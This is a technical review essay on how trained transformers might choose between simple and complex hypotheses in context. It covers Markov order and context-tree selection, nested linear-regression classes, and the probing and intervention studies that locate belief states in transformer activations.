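Of the results on trained networks here, this is the most convincing about mechanism, because the weights themselves contain the table that the score needs. The evidence has limits, though. For the test with different numbers of examples, Wei and colleagues fixed the first layer at its hand-built values, and for the main weight comparison they fixed the output weights. In the fully trained example network, three of the ten first-layer heads did not learn to copy. Standard transformers with MLPs reached similar attention patterns and accuracy, which suggests that the simplified architecture isn't responsible. (The paper also has a theorem about the first gradient step, which concerns how training finds the parents.)

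The match depends on the symbols being discrete. When the tokens are vectors that follow a linear rule with noise, the log-likelihood contains a squared term in the candidate parent, which a dot product between the two lists can't produce. In this setting, trained networks were noticeably worse than the ideal when there were few examples.

All candidate parents are equally complex. Each position has exactly one, the table is known, and choosing a more distant parent adds no parameters.

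### Context trees, where complexity does differ

Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning*, study a task with a real trade-off between simple and complex hypotheses. The task uses variable-order chains, in which the number of earlier symbols that matter depends on what those symbols are. With symbols a, b and c, for example, the next symbol might depend on only the last symbol when that symbol is b or c, but on the last two when the last is a. This chain has five lists of next-symbol probabilities, for the contexts b, c, aa, ba and ca, while an order-1 chain has three and an order-2 chain has nine.

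The lists are also new in every sequence, so the network has to estimate them from the prompt. One can draw such a source as a tree whose root is the empty context and whose branches each add one earlier symbol. Splitting a context into longer ones gives a larger class that contains the original. An order-1 chain is the tree that splits once everywhere, and an order-3 chain is the tree that splits three times everywhere. Deora and colleagues therefore had their networks choose between two particular context trees.

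The ideal predictor has to average over all trees. With three symbols and a maximum depth of 5, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ of them. Context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, does this with one calculation for each of 364 contexts. For a context s, let E(s) be the probability of the symbols that followed s in the prompt, averaged over all possible lists. The algorithm works from the longest contexts to the root and computes

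$$W(s)=\rho\,E(s)+(1-\rho)\prod_q W(qs),$$

where qs is the context s with the symbol q in front, and ρ is the prior probability that the tree stops at s. At maximum depth, W(s) is simply E(s). Each step compares one list for s with separate lists for its longer versions.

The earlier choice between orders 0 and 1 with two symbols is the smallest case of this. Order 0 is the tree that stops at the root, and order 1 is the tree that splits once. The preference for the smaller tree comes from E, a marginal likelihood. The prior on trees favoured splitting in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, because ρ was only 0.15.

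To make the algorithm suitable for a transformer, Zhou and colleagues rewrote its prediction as a mixture over context lengths:

$$p(v\mid X)=\sum_{l=0}^{D}\omega_l\,p(v\mid s_l).$$

Here s_l is the last l symbols of the prompt, D is the maximum depth, and p(v | s_l) is the smoothed n-gram statistic. The weight ω_l is the posterior probability that the tree stops at s_l. Below the maximum depth,

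$$\frac{\omega_l}{\omega_{l-1}}=(1-\rho)\,\frac{E(s_l)\prod_{\text{siblings}}W}{E(s_{l-1})},$$

and at l = D one also divides by ρ. The siblings are the other contexts that extend s_{l−1} by one symbol. If the prompt ends in cb, deciding whether the c matters requires looking at what followed ab and bb as well. A soft-matching head with fixed scales makes no such comparison, since its weights depend only on how many positions match.

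### Trained networks on context trees

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 1,536 symbols, generated by trees of depth up to 5 over a three-symbol alphabet. One-layer networks did only slightly better than predicting from symbol frequencies. Networks with two or more layers followed the ideal predictor fairly closely over the whole sequence, and adding layers helped slightly up to about four. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a classical method that blends n-gram predictions without inferring the tree, did clearly worse, so the networks were doing more than smoothing at one fixed order. Feder and Urbanke cite earlier experiments in which LSTMs also reached the ideal loss on random tree sources, so low loss on this task isn't by itself evidence of an attention circuit.

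Networks with only attention layers also did much worse than full transformers. Zhou and colleagues say this is because attention outputs frequencies, while the weights ω depend on counts.

They show how a network can recover the counts that the construction by Deora and colleagues lacks. A head can measure what came before a context as well as what came after it. If the symbol *a* makes up a third of a 300-symbol prompt and *c* precedes a quarter of those occurrences, then *ca* occurred 300 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 25 times. An MLP can approximate this multiplication.

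With the counts available, D + 2 layers are enough to run the whole algorithm on a context tree of depth D. The first layer copies the preceding symbols, the second collects the statistics, and the remaining D work from the longest contexts towards the root. Heads in these D layers retrieve the scores of sibling contexts from earlier positions where those contexts occurred. A tree of depth 5 would need seven layers by this construction, but trained networks do nearly as well with two.

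To find out why, Zhou and colleagues fixed the attention in both layers at hand-built values and trained only the final MLP and the output layer. With all the counts as input to the MLP, the model performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer, and it got worse as they removed counts. They conclude that the MLP approximates the weights ω from the statistics of the current context and its shorter versions, without the full recursion. However, the differences in performance were small, so this explanation is plausible but others remain possible. In the trained networks, some heads attended to nearby positions, and others to exactly the positions whose last three symbols matched the current ones. These patterns fit the first two layers of the construction but don't show how the network weights the context lengths.

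Of the four results, this one comes nearest to complexity selection:

| Rival hypotheses | Next-symbol probabilities | Do the rivals differ in free parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Lags | Stored in the weights | No |
| Proportions of lags | Stored in the weights | No |
| Parent positions | Stored in the weights | No |
| Context trees | Estimated from the prompt | Yes |
| Orders 1 and 3 | Estimated from the prompt | Yes |

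The last two rows still differ in which positions give evidence about context length. A context tree can use long contexts after a and short ones after b, so only positions that follow b give evidence about b. In the mixture of Deora and colleagues, one order holds for the whole prompt, so every position gives evidence about it. Chains with a single order throughout are also rare among random trees. With ρ = 0.15, about 0.3% of the sources that Zhou and colleagues trained on would be order-1 chains, and a full order-3 chain would practically never occur. Training on trees therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn a single score for the order.

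### From lags to orders

The selective induction head could in principle be adapted to choose between Markov chains of different orders, but its first layer would have to change. That layer uses transition probabilities stored in the weights, which isn't possible when every prompt has a new chain. Each position would have to estimate the probabilities by counting transitions earlier in the prompt.

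Three layers with MLPs would be enough to score a bigram and a tetragram hypothesis and weight their predictions. The first layer copies the preceding symbols to each position. In the second layer, one head at position i attends to earlier positions with the same preceding symbol, and another attends to those with the same three preceding symbols. Each head averages the symbols at those positions, which gives the bigram and tetragram predictions for position i. An MLP can then score each prediction against the symbol that actually occurred. Other second-layer heads collect the two predictions for the next symbol. The third layer averages the scores over the prompt, and its MLP uses them to weight these two predictions.

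The scoring heads must exclude position i itself. Otherwise, a context that occurs for the first time would appear to have predicted its symbol perfectly, which would unfairly favor the tetragram rule in the contexts where it has the least data. With position i excluded, the running scores already include the penalty for complexity.

Shares could probably replace log-probabilities here too. The two-lag proof by D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion relies on the fact that when two distributions are compared and one is the true one, its average share is at least as high as the other's. On an order-1 prompt, the bigram rule is usually closer to the truth, so it should have the higher average share. Shares would do worse where a single observation should be decisive. In the grammar task of Deora and colleagues, one aa rules out the simple grammar but would change a summed share by at most 1.

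The main six-layer network of Deora and colleagues has enough depth for such a circuit. None of these papers tests whether it contains one.

### Why two layers can be too few for lags and enough for orders

Deora and colleagues' two-layer networks told order 1 from order 2, but other two-layer networks failed to select a lag when the lags were 1, 2 and 3. This is unexpected because selecting an order looks harder than selecting a lag, since the network also has to estimate the probabilities.

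Part of the explanation is that two attention layers can handle the lag task if they have enough heads. Wei and colleagues note that a small change to their construction gives exact Bayesian averaging for this task. One such change uses a first-layer head for every past position, so that each position holds a copy of everything before it. A second-layer head then compares the history at the last position with the history at an earlier one, shifted by one step. The dot product adds up log P over all pairs of symbols that are k steps apart, which is the log-likelihood of lag k. For 128 symbols this takes more than a hundred heads. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion tried at most three per layer in their two-layer networks, so their result shows that two layers fail when they have few heads.

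This does not explain the success on orders, because the construction relies on a stored P and far more heads than the 20 per layer that Deora and colleagues used. MLPs are a more likely reason. The introduction to *Selective Induction Heads* describes the failing networks as attention-only. In such a network, scoring, adding up and selecting each take an attention layer, because each step needs the result of the one before. A standard transformer layer has an MLP after its attention, so two layers can perform four steps in sequence. *What One Cannot, Two Can* likewise uses an MLP to save a layer.

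For orders 1 and 2 with three symbols, the four steps could go like this:

1. First-layer attention copies the two preceding symbols to each position.
2. The first MLP gives each of the 27 possible triples its own code.
3. A second-layer head averages the codes over the prompt, which yields the frequency of every triple.
4. The last MLP computes the evidence for each order from these frequencies and weights the predictions.

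One second-layer head is enough here if it averages codes for whole triples. The head in the construction by Deora and colleagues averages individual symbols, so it can't separate the contexts. However, the fourth step requires a lot of computation from a single MLP, and trained models may not do it this way.

The experiments of Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last MLP could use only the statistics for the current context, which would take less computation. In one of the two prompts that end in cb, a followed 20 of the 22 earlier occurrences of cb but only 3 of the 44 other occurrences of b. If we count only whether the next symbol was a, and treat the other 44 occurrences as one group, the odds are about 7 billion to 1 in favor of separate probabilities of a after cb and after the other occurrences of b. The MLP would correctly choose the trigram statistic without using any other context.

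In the other prompt, a followed b half the time in both groups. The odds then favour a shared probability by only about 3 to 1, so a network that relied on this evidence alone would still give the trigram statistic about a quarter of the weight. The ideal predictor pools the evidence from all nine contexts and would usually give it almost none. The shortcut would also choose wrongly on an order-2 prompt if cb had nearly the same next-token probabilities as the other contexts ending in b, but this would barely change the prediction. A two-layer network could therefore stay close to the right statistics on most prompts without representing the order of the whole prompt.

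## How could a transformer choose between regression models of different size?

Deora and colleagues also tested complexity selection on linear regression, where a network has no contexts to count. Each prompt lists input vectors x, each with d numbers, and their noiseless labels y = w·x. The weight vector w is new in every prompt. In the larger class, w has d independent standard normal weights. In the smaller class, only the first d/2 weights are nonzero.

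Deora and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with eight heads per layer on an equal mixture of the two classes, with d = 10 or 20 and up to 39 examples per prompt. The network predicts a single number, the label of a new input. Training minimises the squared error, so the ideal output is the average of the two classes' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

### Two perfect fits that disagree

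Least squares picks the weights that fit the examples best. If there are fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest one. With a normal prior on the weights, that choice also gives the Bayesian prediction.

Take d = 2 and a single example, x = (1, 1) with y = 2. In the smaller class, only the first weight can be nonzero, so w must be (2, 0). In the larger class, the shortest vector that fits is (1, 1). Both fit the example exactly, but for the new input (1, −1) the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 0.

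The same thing happens whenever a prompt from the smaller class has at least d/2 examples but fewer than d. Averaged over 2,000 such prompts, the network's predictions were much closer to the smaller solution. On prompts from the larger class, they were closest to the full-size solution. With d or more examples from the smaller class, the two solutions are the same, so longer prompts can't show which one the network uses.

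A network trained only on the larger class, with d = 10, followed the full-size solution on both kinds of prompt. As with Markov chains, the preference came from the training mixture. (The main network trained on a curriculum that began with fewer active weights, but a network trained without one ended up with the same preference.)

### Why the ideal predictor prefers the smaller model

Suppose d = 20 and the prompt has 12 examples from the smaller class. They determine its ten weights, so the smaller class predicts the 13th label exactly. The larger class has 20 weights, so the examples leave eight directions in weight space undetermined, and its prediction for the 13th label has a variance of about 8. When the label matches the smaller class's prediction, that class receives nearly all the posterior probability.

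The full calculation is easiest with a little noise. Let each label include normal noise with standard deviation σ, and let A_s be the matrix whose T rows hold the first s coordinates of each input. For a class with s active weights,

$$\log p(y\mid A,s)=-\tfrac12\Big[\log\det(A_sA_s^\top+\sigma^2I)+y^\top(A_sA_s^\top+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y+T\log 2\pi\Big].$$

The determinant measures how widely the class spreads its probability over possible labels, and the next term measures how poorly the actual labels fit. For T between d/2 and d, the smaller class's matrix has T − d/2 eigenvalues equal to σ², while all T eigenvalues of the larger class's matrix stay well above zero. On a prompt from the smaller class, the odds favouring that class therefore grow like (1/σ)^(T − d/2) as the noise shrinks, and are infinite when there is no noise.

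Deora and colleagues instead derive a finite ratio for the noiseless case that becomes very large as d grows. Their formula divides a density over a d/2-dimensional set of possible labels by a density over all T dimensions, so its value depends on the units of the labels. Correcting this strengthens their conclusion, because the posterior probability of the smaller class is then exactly one with more than d/2 examples.

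### A contradiction or a graded comparison?

In the noiseless task, the examples can be just as decisive in favor of the larger model. Eleven examples from a 20-weight model will almost surely not fit any ten-weight model, so they rule out the smaller class. A network could therefore fit the smaller model, check whether any error remains, and switch to the larger model if so, without comparing two scores.

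This makes the regression result weaker evidence for a graded comparison than the Markov result. Under the Markov priors, an order-1 chain could generate any sequence that an order-3 chain generates, even if the probability is very low, so a transformer can't rule out the order-1 chain by detecting a contradiction.

With d/2 examples or fewer, the smaller model can fit any labels, so the check is useless. But in this set-up, a network could still roughly guess the class from the size of the labels, without fitting anything. Each active weight has the same variance in both classes, so labels from the larger class have about twice the variance of labels from the smaller one (20 instead of 10 when d = 20).

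With noisy labels, we could tell a contradiction check from a graded comparison. In the two-weight example, suppose the second input is (1, −1). The smaller class predicts a label near 2, while the larger class predicts a wide spread of labels centered near 0. The table gives the posterior probability of the smaller class for three possible second labels, assuming equal priors.

| Second label | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
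|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

A network that checks for a contradiction with some fixed tolerance would jump from one model's prediction to the other's as the label moved away from 2. The ideal prediction would shift gradually, at a rate that depends on the noise. The difference would be clearest on prompts where each model has a posterior probability near one half.

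There is some evidence that trained transformers can make a graded comparison in regression. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, trained a network on 20-weight problems whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. Any labels are possible at either noise level, so again the labels can't rule out either level. The ideal predictor mixes two versions of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and the version for the higher noise level has the larger penalty. The network came close to the lowest possible error at both noise levels, and with 20 examples it beat ridge regression with any single penalty. Every problem had 20 weights, though, so the network was not choosing between models of different size.

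### Two ways to build a selector

The same paper shows how a transformer could run several algorithms and choose among them. The basic ingredient is gradient descent on the prompt's examples, carried out inside the network while its own weights stay fixed. One step for least squares is

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w\cdot x_i)\,x_i,$$

where N is the number of examples and η the step size. An attention layer can compute this sum. The query carries the current estimate of w, each key carries an example's input and label, and the value carries the input. The scores are then the prediction errors, and adding up the weighted values gives the update. (The construction replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero, so positive and negative errors need separate heads.) Each further layer takes another step.

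In the first selection method, the network splits the examples into a training part and a validation part. It runs K algorithms on the training part, measures each one's error on the validation part, and outputs the prediction of the algorithm with the lowest error, or the average prediction of those with close to the lowest error. Once the K predictions are in the residual stream, the selection takes three layers.

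The second method tests the prompt before fitting any model. In the paper's example, the network checks whether all labels are 0 or 1. If they are, it uses logistic regression, a standard method for classification. Otherwise, it uses least squares.

| Construction | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression with one penalty, to accuracy ε | grows with log(1/ε) | up to 3 |
| Ridge regression with K penalties, selected by validation error | grows with log(1/ε) | grows with K |
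| Near-ideal prediction for K noise levels and N examples | grows with log N | grows with K |
| Test for binary labels | 1 | 6 |

Validation would work on the task of Deora and colleagues. With d = 20 and 15 examples from the smaller class, a network could fit both models to 12 examples and test them on the other three. The smaller model would predict all three labels exactly, while the larger model's errors would have a variance of about 4. On a prompt from the larger class, the smaller model would usually predict far worse than the larger one. Like running scores, validation tests predictions on labels left out of the fit. It doesn't require the determinant, and it still works when the labels are noisy.

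It also wastes data, because the validation examples don't help estimate the weights. For mixed noise levels, Bai and colleagues prove that the error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most order (log K / N)^(1/3). Halving that bound requires eight times as many examples.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist. Another theorem guarantees low error for the network with the lowest training loss among all networks of a given size. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network, or that the network selects a regression model by validation. Bai and colleagues leave the inner workings of trained networks to future work.

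The depth required also casts doubt on a literal reading. The upper bound on the number of layers needed for one ridge regression grows with the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. With 15 examples and ten active coordinates, that ratio is typically several tens, and the bound is hundreds of layers. The network of Deora and colleagues had 12. However, the bound applies only to plain gradient descent, and a trained network presumably uses a faster method or computes a rougher fit.

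### Prompts from outside the training mixture

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, studied a harder version of the choice. Their smaller class has two non-zero weights out of 20, and which two changes from prompt to prompt, with 190 possible pairs. They scaled the labels to have the same variance in both classes, so the network couldn't use label size to tell the classes apart. A 12-layer network trained on an equal mixture of the two classes did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone.

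They then gave the network functions with other numbers of non-zero weights, and 16 noiseless examples of each. Its predictions matched those of the network trained only on two-weight functions when nearly all weights were zero, and those of the network trained only on 20-weight functions when few were zero. With about three to seven non-zero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two networks.

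No two-weight model can fit 16 noiseless examples of a function with four non-zero weights, so an ideal predictor for this mixture would give the 20-weight class all of its posterior, as would a strict check for contradictions. The trained network did not commit fully to that class, and its behaviour looks more like a soft comparison of how well each class fits. This compromise did not reduce its accuracy, probably because the true function was much sparser than the larger class assumes.

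In other tests the predictions were poor. A network trained on straight lines and cosine waves of one variable predicted each well, but not a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum and erratic when both contributed substantially. Even the ideal predictor cannot handle such a sum well, because the sum has zero probability under both classes. Waves with extreme frequencies are a fairer test, because the training distribution allows them. Only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5, and predictions degraded badly once the frequencies became that rare.

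Unexpectedly, a network with 1.2 million parameters did about as well as one with 9.5 million on 20-weight prompts but significantly worse on two-weight prompts. A class with fewer free weights can be harder to compute with, since on two-weight prompts the network first has to find out which two inputs matter. It doesn't have to do this for the smaller class of Deora and colleagues, where the active weights are always the first half. In the Markov experiments, the narrowest network had trouble with the larger class instead.

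### Circuits for in-context regression

No one has yet identified the circuit that chooses between regression models of different size in a trained transformer. Yadlowsky and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of mechanism. The literature review in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) credits Bai and colleagues with finding that transformers switch between learning algorithms, but describes no circuit that does the switching. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses how trained attention circuits solve linear regression, but not how a network picks a model size.

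The task allows a fairly simple design. The order of the examples doesn't matter, so a network can attend equally to all of them and average their features. For d = 20, it would need 231 averages, covering the products of input coordinates, the products of inputs with labels, and the squared labels. Together with the number of examples, these determine both least-squares solutions and both marginal likelihoods. MLPs would have to compute the products before the averaging and do the rest of the calculation after it, including the equivalent of inverting a matrix.

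Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse a simplified transformer of this shape. They prove that the network with the lowest training loss approaches the ideal predictor for a mixture of regression families as the number of features and training prompts grows. They also prove that uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. That rate can't hold for nested classes with noisy labels when the smaller class produced the data. The odds in its favour then grow only as a power of the number of examples, as they do for Markov orders, and that power is about five if the larger class has ten extra weights. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a pretrained transformer can learn at the best possible rate for each task's difficulty,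 including when tasks vary in the number of relevant dimensions. Neither result identifies a mechanism in a trained network.

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) provides the closest causal evidence. Its regression problems have 256 possible weight vectors, arranged as the leaves of a binary tree with eight levels. Each branching point corresponds to one input coordinate, and the sign of the weight on that coordinate determines which branch comes next. A network can therefore find the right vector by measuring one weight, following the branch its sign indicates, and measuring the next.

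One experiment limited how many numbers the examples could pass to one another through attention. An eight-layer network that passed one number per layer predicted better than a one-layer network that passed eight at once, because each measurement could depend on earlier results. Depth gave no advantage when the regression weights came from a normal distribution instead, because the best measurements then don't depend on earlier results.

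To test whether the network worked this way, Raj and Reddy recorded the keys it used on one prompt and used them to replace its keys on another, from a chosen layer onwards. The keys determine what each layer measures. The error rose sharply when the two prompts' paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. The replacement had little effect if the paths separated late or if it began in a late layer. The result also held in a more conventional transformer without a softmax.

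A transformer could select model size in a similar way, with early layers testing whether the second half of the coordinates matters and later layers reading only the relevant coordinates. The experiment doesn't test this, because its 256 vectors are equally simple, each with exactly eight non-zero weights.

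## Where in the network is the belief about the hypothesis held?

If a network mixes the predictions of two hypothesis classes, some part of it has to set the weights of the mixture. The network could compute the posterior probability of each class and store these probabilities for later components to use. Researchers call such a stored distribution a belief, meaning only a probability distribution over something hidden, given the prompt. Most research on beliefs in transformers concerns hidden states or hidden causes, not complexity, but the same methods could be used to look for beliefs about complexity.

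### Reading a belief from the activations

The usual tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs the network on many prompts, records the residual stream h at some layer, and calculates the exact posterior b for each prompt. Linear regression then finds the matrix W and the vector c that bring

$$\hat b = Wh + c$$

as close as possible to b. If the fit also holds on new prompts, the activations contain the posterior in a form that a single matrix can extract, so the network's own weight matrices could extract it too.

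Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the model can keep a probability for every state and update it after each symbol. If the row vector η holds these probabilities, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of outputting x while moving from one state to another, the update is

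$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where **1** is a column of ones.

Their first model, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal. Using the probe, they found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream that reproduced this fractal. The fit held when they used 20% of the inputs to find the plane and the other 80% to test it. It vanished when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

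In Mess3, though, the next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief, and there are three of each, so each determines the other. Any network that predicts well must therefore carry this information near its output. The second model, RRXOR, outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It is a better test because an observer can have 36 different beliefs about its state, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit.

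The probe failed on each layer of the RRXOR network separately but worked on the activations of all layers combined. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore keeps information that it does not need for its next-bit prediction.

### A readable belief may not be in use

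A successful probe shows that information is present, but later components may not use it. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the posterior. For example, a probe for Markov order could rely on how even the symbol frequencies are. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether their networks use the beliefs for Bayesian updating. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-written weights that solves RRXOR perfectly, although no linear probe can read the belief from it.

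*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) shows how much of a probe's success can come from sources other than the belief it is meant to detect. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text and probed it for the posterior over the eight directions.

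At the best layer, the probe reached an R² of 0.49. Its top guess was right for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. But a probe on a control network reached 0.41 and 52% on the same documents, even though that network was trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. Most of the probe's success therefore didn't depend on the network having learned the ring. On tokens before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring doesn't help, the probes did equally well on both networks.

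### Do different layers do different parts of the inference?

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses probes and also removes components from the network. Most of its claims about mechanism rest on two of its four tasks. In one, the prompt reveals an unknown one-to-one mapping on 20 symbols, pair by pair, so the output for a new input is equally likely to be any unused symbol. A six-layer network's uncertainty differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

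In the other task, the prompt starts with an encoding of a five-state hidden Markov model, followed by symbols from that model. A nine-layer transformer was off by 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 symbols and by 0.029 bits at 50 symbols. A network of the same size without attention was off by about 0.4 bits at both lengths. Transformers also did well on the remaining tasks, regression with three weights and looking up stored pairs.

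The paper proposes that early, middle and late layers have different jobs. The table sets out the evidence for each.

| Proposed job | Pattern in the activations | Effect of removing components |
|---|---|---|
| First layer sets up the hypotheses | Keys for different symbols are nearly at right angles | One first-layer head matters far more than any other |
| Middle layers eliminate hypotheses | Queries match fewer keys in deeper layers | Removing any layer raises the error more than tenfold |
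| Late layers refine the probabilities | Attention outputs spread out along a curve ordered by uncertainty | A network trained without late attention does badly on long sequences |

The head ablation is good evidence that the first layer does something essential. The keys' angles are weaker evidence of what it does. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052. The paper compares this with 0.082 for random vectors, but independent random directions in 192 dimensions would average about 0.058, so the keys are barely closer to orthogonal than random directions would be.

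The ablation shows that the network needs every layer, but it doesn't show that any of the middle layers eliminates hypotheses. The mapping task doesn't require step-by-step elimination. In principle, one head could attend to all earlier outputs and lower their probabilities at once, leaving the unused symbols equally likely. A network could do this without representing a posterior over the roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings.

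The test of late attention used a separate network trained without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 21 times that of the full network at 20 symbols and 62 times at 50. Late attention thus seems to matter most for continuing the updates beyond the training length, which is more than refining probabilities. Linear probes for the posterior's uncertainty improved most across the MLPs, and the paper takes this to mean that MLPs do most of the numerical updating while attention fetches the information. (A companion paper derives a similar division of labour from the gradients.)

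None of these experiments tests whether changing a belief inside the network changes the prediction to match. The paper limits its claim to tracking hidden states and eliminating hypotheses, "not general Bayesian model selection".

### From separate clues to a belief

Exact updating for a hidden Markov model is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before it. A single attention layer instead adds up contributions from all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer can do with Mess3 and compared this with trained one-layer networks. The layer can treat each past symbol as a separate clue:

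$$P(S_d)+\sum_{s\le d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-P(S_d)\big],$$

where S_d is the hidden state at the current position d and z_s is the symbol at position s.

In Mess3, a token's evidence about the current hidden state weakens by a constant factor with each step back. If each state moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15, the factor is 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55. The trained network's attention weights fell off at this rate. After attention, the residual stream formed the fractal predicted by summing this weighted evidence, and the MLP then transformed it into the fractal of the exact beliefs.

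The theory also predicted that one head would fail when the probability of moving to each other state is above 1/3, because the factor is then negative and attention weights can't be. Networks with one head did worse in these cases, and adding a second head with opposite values solved the problem. This explains in detail how attention and the MLP could build a belief together, although the evidence comes from matching weights and activations, not from interventions on the belief.

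A belief about Markov order is easier to update in one respect, because the order stays the same throughout the prompt. Old evidence therefore counts as much as new evidence, and the scores can be added together. However, the posterior depends on these totals, and attention produces averages.

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes a trained network that avoids this problem. In the task, each example consists of three symbols in random order, one for a parent variable and two for its children. Every variable has one of two values, and each child shares the parent's value with probability p. There are three contexts, each with its own symbols and p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). If both children come first, the network has to infer the parent's value from them. With p = 0.8, one child gives odds of 4 to 1 that the parent shares its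 value, two children that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree give even odds.

The experiment used 45 networks, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. In one of its three contexts, each network was never trained to predict the parent after both children. It could learn this prediction only by transferring what it had learned from the other two contexts.

Only one of the two attention layers affected the predictions, and it roughly averaged the vectors of the symbols seen so far. Along one direction in the residual stream, this average is positive for one parent value, negative for the other, and zero if the children disagree. Two agreeing children give the same average as one child, so after attention the coordinate along this direction holds the sign of the evidence but not its strength.

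The final layer normalisation strengthens the belief because it divides the residual stream by its overall size, which is smaller after two children than after one. The size falls because each symbol's vector also contains a part that identifies its variable. The three variables' parts sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. This effect accounts for most of the increase in the parent's log odds.

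The method transferred only partly to the withheld case. The odds were right with one child but too weak with two agreeing children, because the stream shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts. The divergence from the exact prediction was about ten times the overall average, but still far below a random baseline's.

### Changing the belief

Mohammadpour and Franke write that representing a belief is necessary but not sufficient for a computation to be called Bayesian. To test whether the network uses the belief, they added or subtracted multiples of one unit of belief along the coordinate, just after the attention layer.

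When the network had seen one child, each unit changed the parent's log odds by slightly less than log(p/(1 − p)), the evidence that one real child provides. After two children, the effect of the same push was larger by almost exactly the factor that the normalisation predicts.

They also checked the prediction for the child that had not yet appeared. Let r be the probability that the parent has a given value and q the probability that this child has it. Under Bayes' rule,

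$$2q-1=(2p-1)(2r-1).$$

For p = 0.8, raising the odds for the parent from 4:1 to 16:1 should raise q from 0.68 to about 0.76. The networks' predictions followed this relation closely over the whole range of pushes, and most closely for p = 0.9.

This is the best evidence here that a trained transformer uses a belief, because we wouldn't expect a direction that only made one parent symbol more likely to change the child's prediction by the right amount. However, the belief summarises at most two observations. The cancellation that measures the number of observations wouldn't work for 300 symbols, so a network that adds up evidence about Markov order would need another way to turn averages into totals.

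### Beliefs with more than one dimension

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on symbols that each combine the outputs of five hidden processes. A joint belief about all five would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only two each, or ten in total. In the trained networks, about ten dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, and each process had its own subspace at right angles to the others. When the processes were not fully independent, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, although this made them less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually.

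This result doesn't predict that a belief about Markov order also has its own subspace. The order and the chain's probabilities are not independent given the prompt, since order 1 forces many of the 27 lists to be identical.

A belief may also lie along a curve instead of a straight line. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model random numbers from a normal distribution. Linear probes identified the mean from the activations with up to 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on two neighbouring means didn't work for distant ones. When they pushed activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the output distribution was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Moving along the curve kept the width about right. Pushing activations in a straight line along a supposed complexity coordinate could likewise distort the prediction,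 even if the network does use the belief.

The search is harder still when the hidden variables are unknown. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, and none of three randomly assembled controls passed this test. Pushing the activations towards a corner was less informative, because most candidates scored no higher than the controls, which scored 0.15 to 0.36. Only one candidate, which seems to track grammatical person, both passed the prediction test and scored above the controls, at 0.42.

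### What a belief about complexity would look like

All these beliefs are about a state, a cause or a parameter within one kind of model. None is about whether a smaller or a larger hypothesis class applies, and none of the papers cited here reports a search for a belief about Markov order. Deora and colleagues, whose networks would be the obvious place to look, analysed only outputs.

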